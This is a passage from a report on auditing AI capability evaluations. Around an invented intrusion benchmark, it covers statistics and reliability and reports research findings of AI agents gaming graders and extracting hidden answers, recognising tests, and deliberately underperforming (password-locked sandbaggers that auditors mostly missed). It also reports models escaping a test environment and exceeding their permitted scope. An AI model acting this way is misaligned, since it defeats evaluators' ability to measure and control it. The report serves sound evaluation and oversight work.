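These rates are lower bounds, because a review can miss cases. CAISI had too many transcripts for staff to read, so it gave them to several language models, along with a list of known kinds of cheating, examples of what should and should not count, and the intended solution. Each model scored its confidence in its finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average score of at least 5, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. A different cut-off would have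 given different rates. While developing the system, staff preferred "overzealous" reviewers, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a case that the software missed.

Other evaluators have found larger effects. CAISI reports that agents' performance fell by about 15 per cent when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more.

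CAISI's suggested practices start with reviewing transcripts, ideally with software that compares them with the intended solutions. It also advises evaluators to remove loopholes, which they can do by deleting traces of the solution, adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, or stopping agents from editing the files used in scoring. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but in cyber tests it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites. Stricter limits are not always better, because real attackers have internet access and a test without it may understate how much a model can help them.

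The rules in the prompt should match the ones the evaluator means to enforce. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up further details of the vulnerability, although its staff thought it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. The new instructions allow that download but ban published analyses and attack code. Evaluators should check for violations and mark them as failures. CAISI also wants benchmark designers to specify what agents may use, after finding that it had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others had run it without.

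### How to count a cheated task

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule for counting changed the result enormously. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

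| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the reliable range |

Each way of handling these attempts can distort the result. Counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it may not have. Leaving it out can remove data on the hardest tasks, where agents may cheat most, and METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

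The same choice could decide the invented case. Suppose the auditor reads the transcripts of the 43 successes and finds that the model reached five of them by crashing the target machine or finding a published walkthrough. The score is then

- 38 / 200 = 19 per cent if the five count as failures,
- 38 / 195 = 19.5 per cent if the auditor leaves them out,
- 43 / 200 = 21.5 per cent if they count as successes.

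The threshold is 20 per cent, so a developer who could choose the rule after seeing the results could also choose the verdict. A standard would therefore have to fix the rule before the test. The best rule depends on the claim. A buyer who wants to know what a model can be relied on to do should count cheating as failure. When a developer claims that a dangerous ability stays below a limit, the cautious rule is to count the five tasks as solved until a rerun without the loophole shows otherwise. If the model solved two of the five in that rerun, its total would be 40, which is exactly the threshold.

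Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after a better detector found unintended solutions. It marked three solutions as wrong in the single-agent result, which fell from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. For the multi-agent result, it removed the leaks and reran 11 problems instead. Eight remained correct, and the score fell by the same 0.24 points. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points. These differences are tiny, but the choice between marking down and rerunning could matter a great deal on tests with more cheating.

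A rule fixed in advance doesn't make every result usable. METR had a standard rule and still declined to treat 11.3 hours, or either of the other figures, as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. A standard should require evaluators to report the number of cheating attempts and the result under each way of counting them. If the verdict depends on how they are counted, the auditor should withhold it until reruns have settled the disputed tasks.

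### How often models recognise a test

Evaluators have several ways to measure whether a model recognises a test, and the results are not interchangeable. The simplest is to read the model's written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Such figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Models that produce no reasoning text mention evaluation in under 1 per cent of runs, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

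Li and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models can recognise an evaluation. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models questions such as whether a conversation served a practical task or a measurement. AUC scores, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In all three commercial families, the newest model did best.

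Models should show more recognition when asked directly than when unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and all the models judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognises a test without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and it could tell test prompts from real ones for all six, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. *Evaluation Awareness*, a secondary digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of suspecting a test in about 29 per cent of test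 transcripts.

Models that recognise a test do not always behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that detecting a test, behaving differently in it and responding to attempts to control that difference can diverge substantially. Anthropic found that recognising a test had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. It described the rates of evaluation awareness in the later Mythos 5 as significant, and said this awareness was "not always verbalized".

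The effect on the inference from test to deployment can still be large, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in a share *r* of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *q* of tests. Evaluators will measure

(1 − *q*) × *r*.

If *r* is 5 per cent and *q* is 80 per cent, they measure 1 per cent. To calculate *r* from the measured rate, they would need to know *q*, and the methods above give only rough limits for it. If *q* could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, a measured rate of 1 per cent would be compatible with a real rate between 1.4 and 5 per cent. A measured rate of zero is even harder to interpret, because a model that recognised every test would produce it whatever its real rate.

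Awareness therefore does the most damage to tests of inclination, such as whether a model deceives its users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Awareness does less damage to tests of capability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, even if it recognised the exercise. If it recognised the exercise and failed, the result is doubtful because it might have held back.

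### Deliberate underperformance

A model that holds back its ability could score below a threshold and reach the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors would notice, using a contest between two teams. One team trained five models from the same base model. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers verify the concealed ability. The other three did not hide any ability but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

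The second team had 160 hours of work to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly accusing all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. The underperformance was hard to see because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a real but weaker model. Classifiers applied to the models' internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

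The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but training on other tasks did not. The demonstration also sometimes raised the scores of honest models, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is easier than detecting it. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do may not need to detect it. In the invented case, the auditor could train a copy of the model on a few solved intrusion tasks from outside the 200 and run the test again. If the score rose from 17 to 25 per cent, the auditor could not tell whether the model had been holding back or had learned from the training. Either way, a small amount of training would have put the model above the threshold.

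The experiment used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and people who wanted to deceive auditors had taught the sandbagging models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models are unlikely to sandbag without being detected by basic monitoring, and that training might not restore the performance of a model that sandbagged without being taught to.

### When a test reaches real systems

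Cheating can also harm people outside the test. PYMNTS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face's platform. METR investigated the incident and, in findings published in August, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is also the motive behind ordinary grader gaming.

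OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The improvement may be real, but Astra may also recognise the test. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish, and that Astra's "monitorability" is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

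On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes events in which an attacker planted the instruction. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

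Before a test, evaluators should give agents access only to what the task requires, state the limits in the instructions, and restrict network access to a list of approved destinations where possible. They should expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the set-up. According to National Law Review, the later practices also say that evaluators should assess the risks in advance and start only when their leadership accepts those risks. During the test, evaluators should monitor the model, its harness and the network, and make sure agents cannot interfere with the monitors or the logs.

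If an incident occurs, evaluators should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence, including actions the system blocked. They should restart the runs only after verifying that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, meet any legal duty to report, and then share details voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA.

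These controls can conflict with the aims of a capability test. A short list of approved websites may remove tools that a real attacker would have, and explicit boundaries may make it more obvious to a model that it is being tested. Still, a somewhat less realistic test is more acceptable than a real intrusion. The developer should state which restrictions were in force so that readers can judge how they might have affected the score.

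### What transcripts could settle about the 200 tasks

For each of the 43 successes, the auditor could read the commands in the transcript to decide whether the model broke in by a route the task allows. The transcripts would also show whether the model tried to leave the simulated network and whether it wrote that it was being tested.

Memorised solutions are harder to identify. Suppose the model went straight to the weakness in six of the 38 proper successes, without exploring the network first. It might have recognised a published puzzle, or it might be good at spotting that kind of weakness. The auditor could rebuild the six tasks with the weakness in a different place. If the model solved all six again just as quickly, skill would be the better explanation. If it kept trying the old route, that would be good evidence of contamination.

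The tasks that the model abandoned are harder still to judge. A transcript in which it tries two commands and gives up looks the same whether the model lacked the skill, stopped too early or deliberately held back. Searching the transcripts for words such as "test" or "evaluation" would miss any recognition of the test that the model didn't write down. For these tasks, the auditor would need other methods, such as a harness that makes the model continue, or the brief training that exposed the concealed ability in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.

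## Uncertainty and reliability of the results

Even if the auditor has read the transcripts and accepts all 34 successes from the developer's original run, luck may have affected the count. The model might solve 31 tasks or 37 if the developer repeated the run, and it might do better or worse on 200 other tasks of the same kind. The result is only six tasks short of the threshold, so the auditor needs to know how large these differences could be.

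Practice 3.1 of AI 800-2 covers the analysis of uncertainty, and AI 800-3 covers it in more detail. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft of AI 800-2 names two sources of variation that add together: differences in a model's answers from one attempt to the next, and the evaluator's choice of test items. The draft also warns that an analysis may not account for the prompt format or the conditions in the test environment, which can also shift the result. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check whether a benchmark has enough items for their purpose, but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

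### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues call a model's expected performance on the exact questions in a benchmark its benchmark accuracy, and its expected performance on all similar questions its generalized accuracy. If pᵢ is the probability that the model solves task i in one attempt, and the benchmark has n tasks, then

benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

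generalized accuracy = E(p),

where E(p) is the average of p over the whole population of similar tasks.

The share of successful attempts, 17 per cent in the invented case, is a reasonable estimate of either quantity, but the margin of error is different. If the model attempts each task k times, ordinary sampling theory gives the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) as

W / (n × k) for benchmark accuracy

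B / n + W / (n × k) for generalized accuracy.

W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the model is on a given task. B is the variance of p between tasks. More attempts shrink the term with W, but only more tasks shrink the term with B, because repeating the same 200 tasks gives no information about tasks outside the set.

With one attempt per task, the standard error of generalized accuracy simplifies to √(0.17 × 0.83 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11.8 to 22.2 per cent. If the developer's policy refers to intrusion tasks in general, the test therefore cannot show that the model's success rate is below the 20 per cent threshold. With a larger token budget, the model might reach 43 successes, but the interval would then be 15.8 to 27.2 per cent, so the test could not show that the rate is above the threshold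 either.

Repeated runs make the estimate of benchmark accuracy much more precise, but they help only a little with generalized accuracy. Imagine that they show the model always solving 20 of the tasks, solving 28 about half the time and never solving the other 152. Its average is still 17 per cent, and the 95 per cent intervals are:

| Attempts per task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
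|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 to 19.6% | 11.8 to 22.2% |
| 5 | 15.8 to 18.2% | 12.3 to 21.7% |
| 20 | 16.4 to 17.6% | 12.4 to 21.6% |

From these figures, the auditor could confirm that the model averages less than 20 per cent on the developer's 200 tasks, but not that it would do so on similar tasks in general. Repeating the run on the same tasks would not change this. The upper end of the interval for generalized accuracy would fall below 20 per cent if the developer used about 600 tasks and the success rate stayed the same, or if the model succeeded on 30 or fewer of the 200 tasks.

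An evaluator who tries each task only once cannot calculate an interval for benchmark accuracy, because a single success doesn't show whether the model always solves the task or succeeded by chance. Evaluators often use the familiar formula anyway. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that the formula then gives an interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

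A developer with a score just below a threshold has reason to prefer benchmark accuracy, because its interval is narrower. But attackers don't limit themselves to the developer's 200 tasks, so generalized accuracy is usually the relevant quantity for a claim about danger, provided the tasks represent real intrusions.

### Tasks that resemble one another

The calculation for generalized accuracy assumes that the 200 tasks are unrelated. But the developer may have built 40 simulated networks and written five tasks for each. A model that can get past a network's login page will probably solve several of that network's tasks, and a model that can't may fail all five.

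If each family has m tasks and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 2.7 to 4.6 points, and the interval widens to about 8 to 26 per cent. The 200 tasks give about as much information as 67 unrelated ones, and the developer would need 24 successes or fewer to bring the upper end of the interval below the threshold. The auditor can estimate the correlation from the results, provided the developer discloses which tasks belong to the same family.

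Repeated attempts at one task also form a family. In the example with five attempts per task, an evaluator who treated the 1,000 results as independent would report a standard error of 1.2 points for generalized accuracy instead of the correct 2.4. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites a 2024 paper by Miller that found that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as large as those evaluators typically report. The library's methods are decades old, but according to *evalci*, evaluators lacked a tested tool that fits the form of their data, which is item-by-item results for many models.

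### Generalized linear mixed models

When several models have attempted the same tasks, an evaluator can often get a more precise estimate from a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). These statistical models are well established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. In a simple version for the intrusion tasks, each result comes about in three steps:

1. The language model has an ability θ and the task has a difficulty b. Difficulties vary between tasks along a bell curve, and the evaluator estimates its width from the data.
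2. The gap between ability and difficulty sets the probability of success by the formula that Desai and colleagues used to compare benchmarks, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).
3. Chance decides the outcome, like the toss of a coin that lands on "success" with probability p.

Software then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded successes and failures. The model is called "mixed" because the evaluator treats the abilities as fixed quantities and the difficulties as random draws from a population.

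To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages p over the whole bell curve of difficulties instead of using p for a task of average difficulty, because the two figures can differ. For example, a model with an ability of −2 has a 50 per cent chance of success on a task of difficulty −2, a 12 per cent chance at difficulty 0 and a 2 per cent chance at difficulty 2. Its average over the three tasks is 21 per cent, much higher than its 12 per cent on the middle one.

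The gain in precision comes partly from the other models' results. If 21 models have failed a task, the evaluator has good evidence that the task is hard before looking at the twenty-second model.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from plain averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer comparing such a pair would know which model did better on the benchmark questions, but would not have good evidence that it would do better on similar ones.

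The fitted difficulties can also expose problems in a benchmark. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that what is difficult for people may differ from what is difficult for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. An auditor of the intrusion tasks could use the same method to find tasks that strong models fail and weak ones solve, and check those for faults first.

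A GLMM can also split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. This is useful because tasks with similar average scores can differ in both. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Compared with "Formal Fallacies", the models were more consistent on each question in "Penguins in a Table", but their success varied more from question to question.

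The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. In the simple version above, one ability describes a model on every task, difficulties follow a bell curve, and tasks are not related in families unless the evaluator adds a term for them. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs need more assumptions than plain averages, but notes that evaluators can check some of them against the data. The invented case might well fail such a check. Success rates of 100, 50 and 0 per cent on three groups of tasks may not fit a bell curve, and there are no results from other models to help establish the difficulties. The auditor would do better to ask for the results of the developer's earlier models on the same tasks, or accept the wider interval.

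### Why more tasks may not be enough

The harness is another source of variation, and a statistical model can include a term for it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, did this with 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. They wanted to know whether a ranking of models would stay the same with other tasks and other harnesses. For n tasks and h harnesses, their measure of reliability is

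M / (M + T/n + H/h + R/(n × h)).

M is the variance due to lasting differences between the models. T reflects how much better some models do on particular tasks, H reflects how much better some do with particular harnesses, and R reflects the remaining variation. A value of 1 means the ranking depends only on the models.

As the number of tasks grows, the terms with T and R approach zero, but H/h stays the same. If M and H are equal and the evaluator uses one harness, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks the evaluator adds. A second harness raises that limit to 0.67.

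Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and harness very reliably (0.935 to 0.994). They ranked the underlying models less reliably (0.148 to 0.841), and adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised these values by at most 0.097. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks helped more, raising the projected reliability of rankings across different kinds of agent work from 0.44 to 0.75.

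Nine of the benchmarks came from a public leaderboard with only two or three harnesses for each, so the estimated effect of the harness on any one of them is imprecise. The measure also reflects only how models rank, so it would not detect a better harness that added five points to every model's score. Such a harness would take the model in the invented case from 17 to 22 per cent. The harness therefore matters even more for a claim about a threshold than these results suggest. The interval of 11.8 to 22.2 per cent does not include any of this uncertainty, because the developer used only one harness.

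### Ten attempts at one network

Long exercises are expensive, so evaluators tend to run them only a few times. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to complete the exercise. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder at first reported 2 successes in 10 attempts, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* later reported 3.

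The familiar formula works badly with so few attempts. For a model that failed all ten, it would give a standard error of zero, as though failure were certain. Wilson's formula, which statisticians often use for small samples, gives these intervals:

| Successes in 10 attempts | Success rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 to 28% |
| 2 | 20% | 6 to 51% |
| 3 | 30% | 11 to 60% |
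| 6 | 60% | 31 to 83% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap widely, but that doesn't prove the two versions are equally good, so a direct comparison is better. If chance alone had distributed the nine successes among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 6 would occur about 37 per cent of the time. The later version of Mythos Preview may well be better, but these counts are weak evidence of that. The change from 2 to 3 successes for GPT-5.5 is even weaker evidence of improvement.

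Evaluators can get more information from each run by recording how far the model got. AISI found that the earlier version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Counting only completed attacks would give the same score to a model that fails at step 31 and one that fails at step 2.

All ten attempts also targeted the same network. They can support an estimate of benchmark accuracy for a benchmark with a single task, but they provide almost no information about how success varies between networks, so nobody can calculate an interval for generalized accuracy from them. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never succeeded on AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower". AISI therefore limits its conclusion to saying that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once someone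 has given it access to the network.

Trends across models are uncertain for similar reasons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they represent a new, faster trend.

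One genuine success is enough to show that Mythos Preview can complete the attack, so none of this weakens that finding. The small sample does matter for estimating how often the attack would work or judging whether a newer model is better at it. It also matters when a model never succeeds, because a model that fails all ten attempts might still have a true success rate of 25%.

### Equal accuracy, unequal reliability

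Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs over repeated runs and small changes of conditions, and two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in it. Imagine that model A always solves the same 70 per cent of a set of tasks and always fails the rest, while model B has a 70 per cent chance on every task. If an evaluator picks a task at random and runs it five times, the results are:

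| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of five successes in a row | 70% | 17% |
| Chance of at least one success in five | 70% | 99.8% |

Model B's figures are 0.7⁵ and 1 − 0.3⁵, if its attempts are independent. A business might prefer model A, because its staff can learn which tasks it fails and do those themselves, whereas model B might fail any task on any day. An attacker who can try repeatedly would prefer model B, which will almost always succeed eventually.

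An evaluator can tell the two models apart only by running each task several times and looking at the results task by task. Real models fall between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

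### The Princeton study of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The Princeton comment on AI 800-2 summarises the first version, which covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

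The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that others had found free of errors. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent and changed the format of data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

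From these tests they calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions, which they based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill:

| Dimension | Metrics | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar mix of actions, similar order of actions, similar use of resources | Outcomes varied considerably from run to run, even for the newest models |
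| Robustness | Performance after tool failures, after changes of format and after rewording | Most models coped with tool failures and new formats; rewording caused more trouble |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two | Calibration improved clearly; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Recent models broke fewer rules; most violations were of low or moderate severity |

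A model is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks to which it assigns 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is the model's ability to assign higher confidence to tasks it solves than to tasks it fails. A model that assigned 70 per cent confidence to every task and solved 70 per cent of them would be perfectly calibrated, but these confidence levels would not help a user decide which answers to check.

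The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1 per cent might still have a high average.

The main finding is that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

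The metric for consistent outcomes needs careful reading. If a model solves a task in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that fails every task therefore gets a perfect score, so the score means little without the model's accuracy. Using five runs also makes a model look somewhat more consistent than it is. A model with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but chance makes its results over five runs uneven, so it would score 0.2 on average.

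Readers pointed out a mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of the study. Rabanser and colleagues corrected it and still found only small improvements in reliability. They also used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and had a language model judge the safety violations. They chose the weights in the overall score themselves, and a company that cares mainly about cost or about how well a system handles reworded prompts could reasonably choose others.

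The study gives companies no reason to assume that the next model will be more dependable because it is more capable. Critics might also object that reliability will follow from capability, since a model that solved every task every time would be perfectly accurate and consistent. But companies already use agents that are far from that level.

Princeton University's request for reliability as a separate objective would also change Practice 3.1. Evaluators would report how much each task's outcome varied between runs, the worst outcomes, and the range of failure severity. The draft already lists the number of trials per test item as a setting, but presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton argues that repeated trials are essential. The request fits NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks, which names "valid and reliable"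 as the basis of trustworthy AI.

### The 50 and 80 per cent horizons

METR's time horizons also show how much a result depends on the success rate the evaluator requires. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.

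Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had published at the time. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes as about the same as for older models. Despite the record at 50 per cent, a company that needs four successes in five would therefore have seen almost no progress. These figures date from late 2025, and METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in its calculations.

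If the curve has the logistic shape that METR assumes, the two horizons are enough to draw all of it. The curve then gives a 90 per cent horizon of about seven minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and METR publishes neither. METR explains that it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99 per cent horizon. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. If faults made 1 per cent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could not complete more than 99 per cent.

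Claude Opus 4.5 is also only one model, and over the years METR has found very similar trends for the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. It expects the same at higher success rates. This suggests that the length of task models can do dependably is growing about as fast as the length they can do half the time, but from a much lower starting point. That is more hopeful than the Princeton study's findings, though the two measure different things. A model's 80 per cent horizon can grow because there are fewer tasks it always fails, even if it remains just as inconsistent on the tasks it sometimes solves.

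### One success or every failure

An auditor who examines the risk of misuse may care whether a model succeeds even once in many attempts. In the example with repeated runs, the model always solved 20 of the 200 tasks, solved 28 half the time and never solved 152. The developer's claim is true of the model's average, which was 17 per cent. But an attacker who could attempt each task twice would expect to break into 41 networks, or 20.5 per cent, which is above the threshold. With five attempts the figure is 23.6 per cent.

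Success over many attempts can be estimated from a few trials per task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates how the chance of success is distributed across tasks, then uses this to calculate how often a model would succeed at least once in a given number of attempts. With five trials per task, its estimates closely matched a reference based on 80. The method can also treat different wordings of a prompt as separate cases and estimate how much performance varies between them. This would help analysts measure a source of variation that, according to Practice 3.1, they may miss. The method can't detect an ability that appears in none of the trials, so a model that fails a task five times may have a small chance of success or none.

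For a company that wants to use the same model to test its own defences, the relevant figure is the share of tasks on which the model would succeed five times out of five, which is much lower, at about 10 per cent. If an engineer reviews the model's work and can run it again, failures waste some time. If the model works alone, each failure takes effect before anyone notices. Princeton University's comment therefore recommends that evaluators state which kind of use their results support. An agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

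Some failures are too serious to average with other results. When the electricity company tested the model on a copy of its network, the model twice tried to enter a machine that was off limits. Even if the model stayed within its permitted area in 99 per cent of jobs, the chance of 100 jobs in a row without a violation would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After 100 jobs without a violation, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the violation rate is below about 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 jobs without a violation, under conditions close enough to real use for the result to apply there.

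## From a score to a judgement of danger

The developer in the invented case set a threshold of 20 per cent because it believed a model above that level could help criminals break into real networks. Even a perfectly reliable score on simulated networks would not show that the model could do so. To judge danger from the score, an auditor has to make assumptions about who would use the model and what would otherwise stop them.

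### From correct answers to a harmful act

Biology shows these assumptions most clearly, because a person has to do the physical work. If a model answers most questions on a virology test correctly, a company might conclude that it could help someone make a biological weapon. That conclusion depends on five inferences:

| Inference | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From correct answers to knowledge of the subject | The questions represent the subject | They cover only what textbooks contain |
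| From the model's knowledge to help for a person | The person asks the right questions and notices wrong answers | A novice follows a plausible mistake |
| From help to added ability | The person could not have got the same help elsewhere | A search engine would have been enough |
| From added ability at one stage to a finished project | No other stage stops the person | The person lacks materials or manual skill |
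| From a finished project to harm | The person intends harm and nobody intervenes | A supplier or the police notice in time |

The fourth inference, from one stage to a finished project, is easy to overlook. If a project has five stages and a novice has an independent 50 per cent chance of completing each, the novice will finish the project about 3 per cent of the time. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90 per cent increases this to about 6 per cent, while a model that raises the chance at every stage to only 60 per cent increases it to about 8 per cent. A benchmark for that one stage would give the first model the higher score, although the second is more dangerous.

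In network intrusion, the model can do much of the work itself. A criminal using an agent still has to choose a target and avoid arrest, but doesn't need to understand each command. The 200 tasks are therefore closer to the feared harm than biology questions would be.

### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers calculate the uplift that people get from an AI system as a difference:

uplift = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it.

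They can also express the increase as a ratio. A rise from 5 to 10 per cent and one from 40 to 45 per cent are both five percentage points, but the first doubles the success rate and the second increases it by an eighth.

To measure how much an AI system helps novices, researchers usually run a randomized controlled trial (RCT), in which chance decides who gets the system and who works without it. They need two groups because a novice can learn a task for the first time only once. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in other ways, so the system is the likely cause of any large difference in their results.

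*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which looked at worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants. The researchers repeatedly had trouble with four choices.

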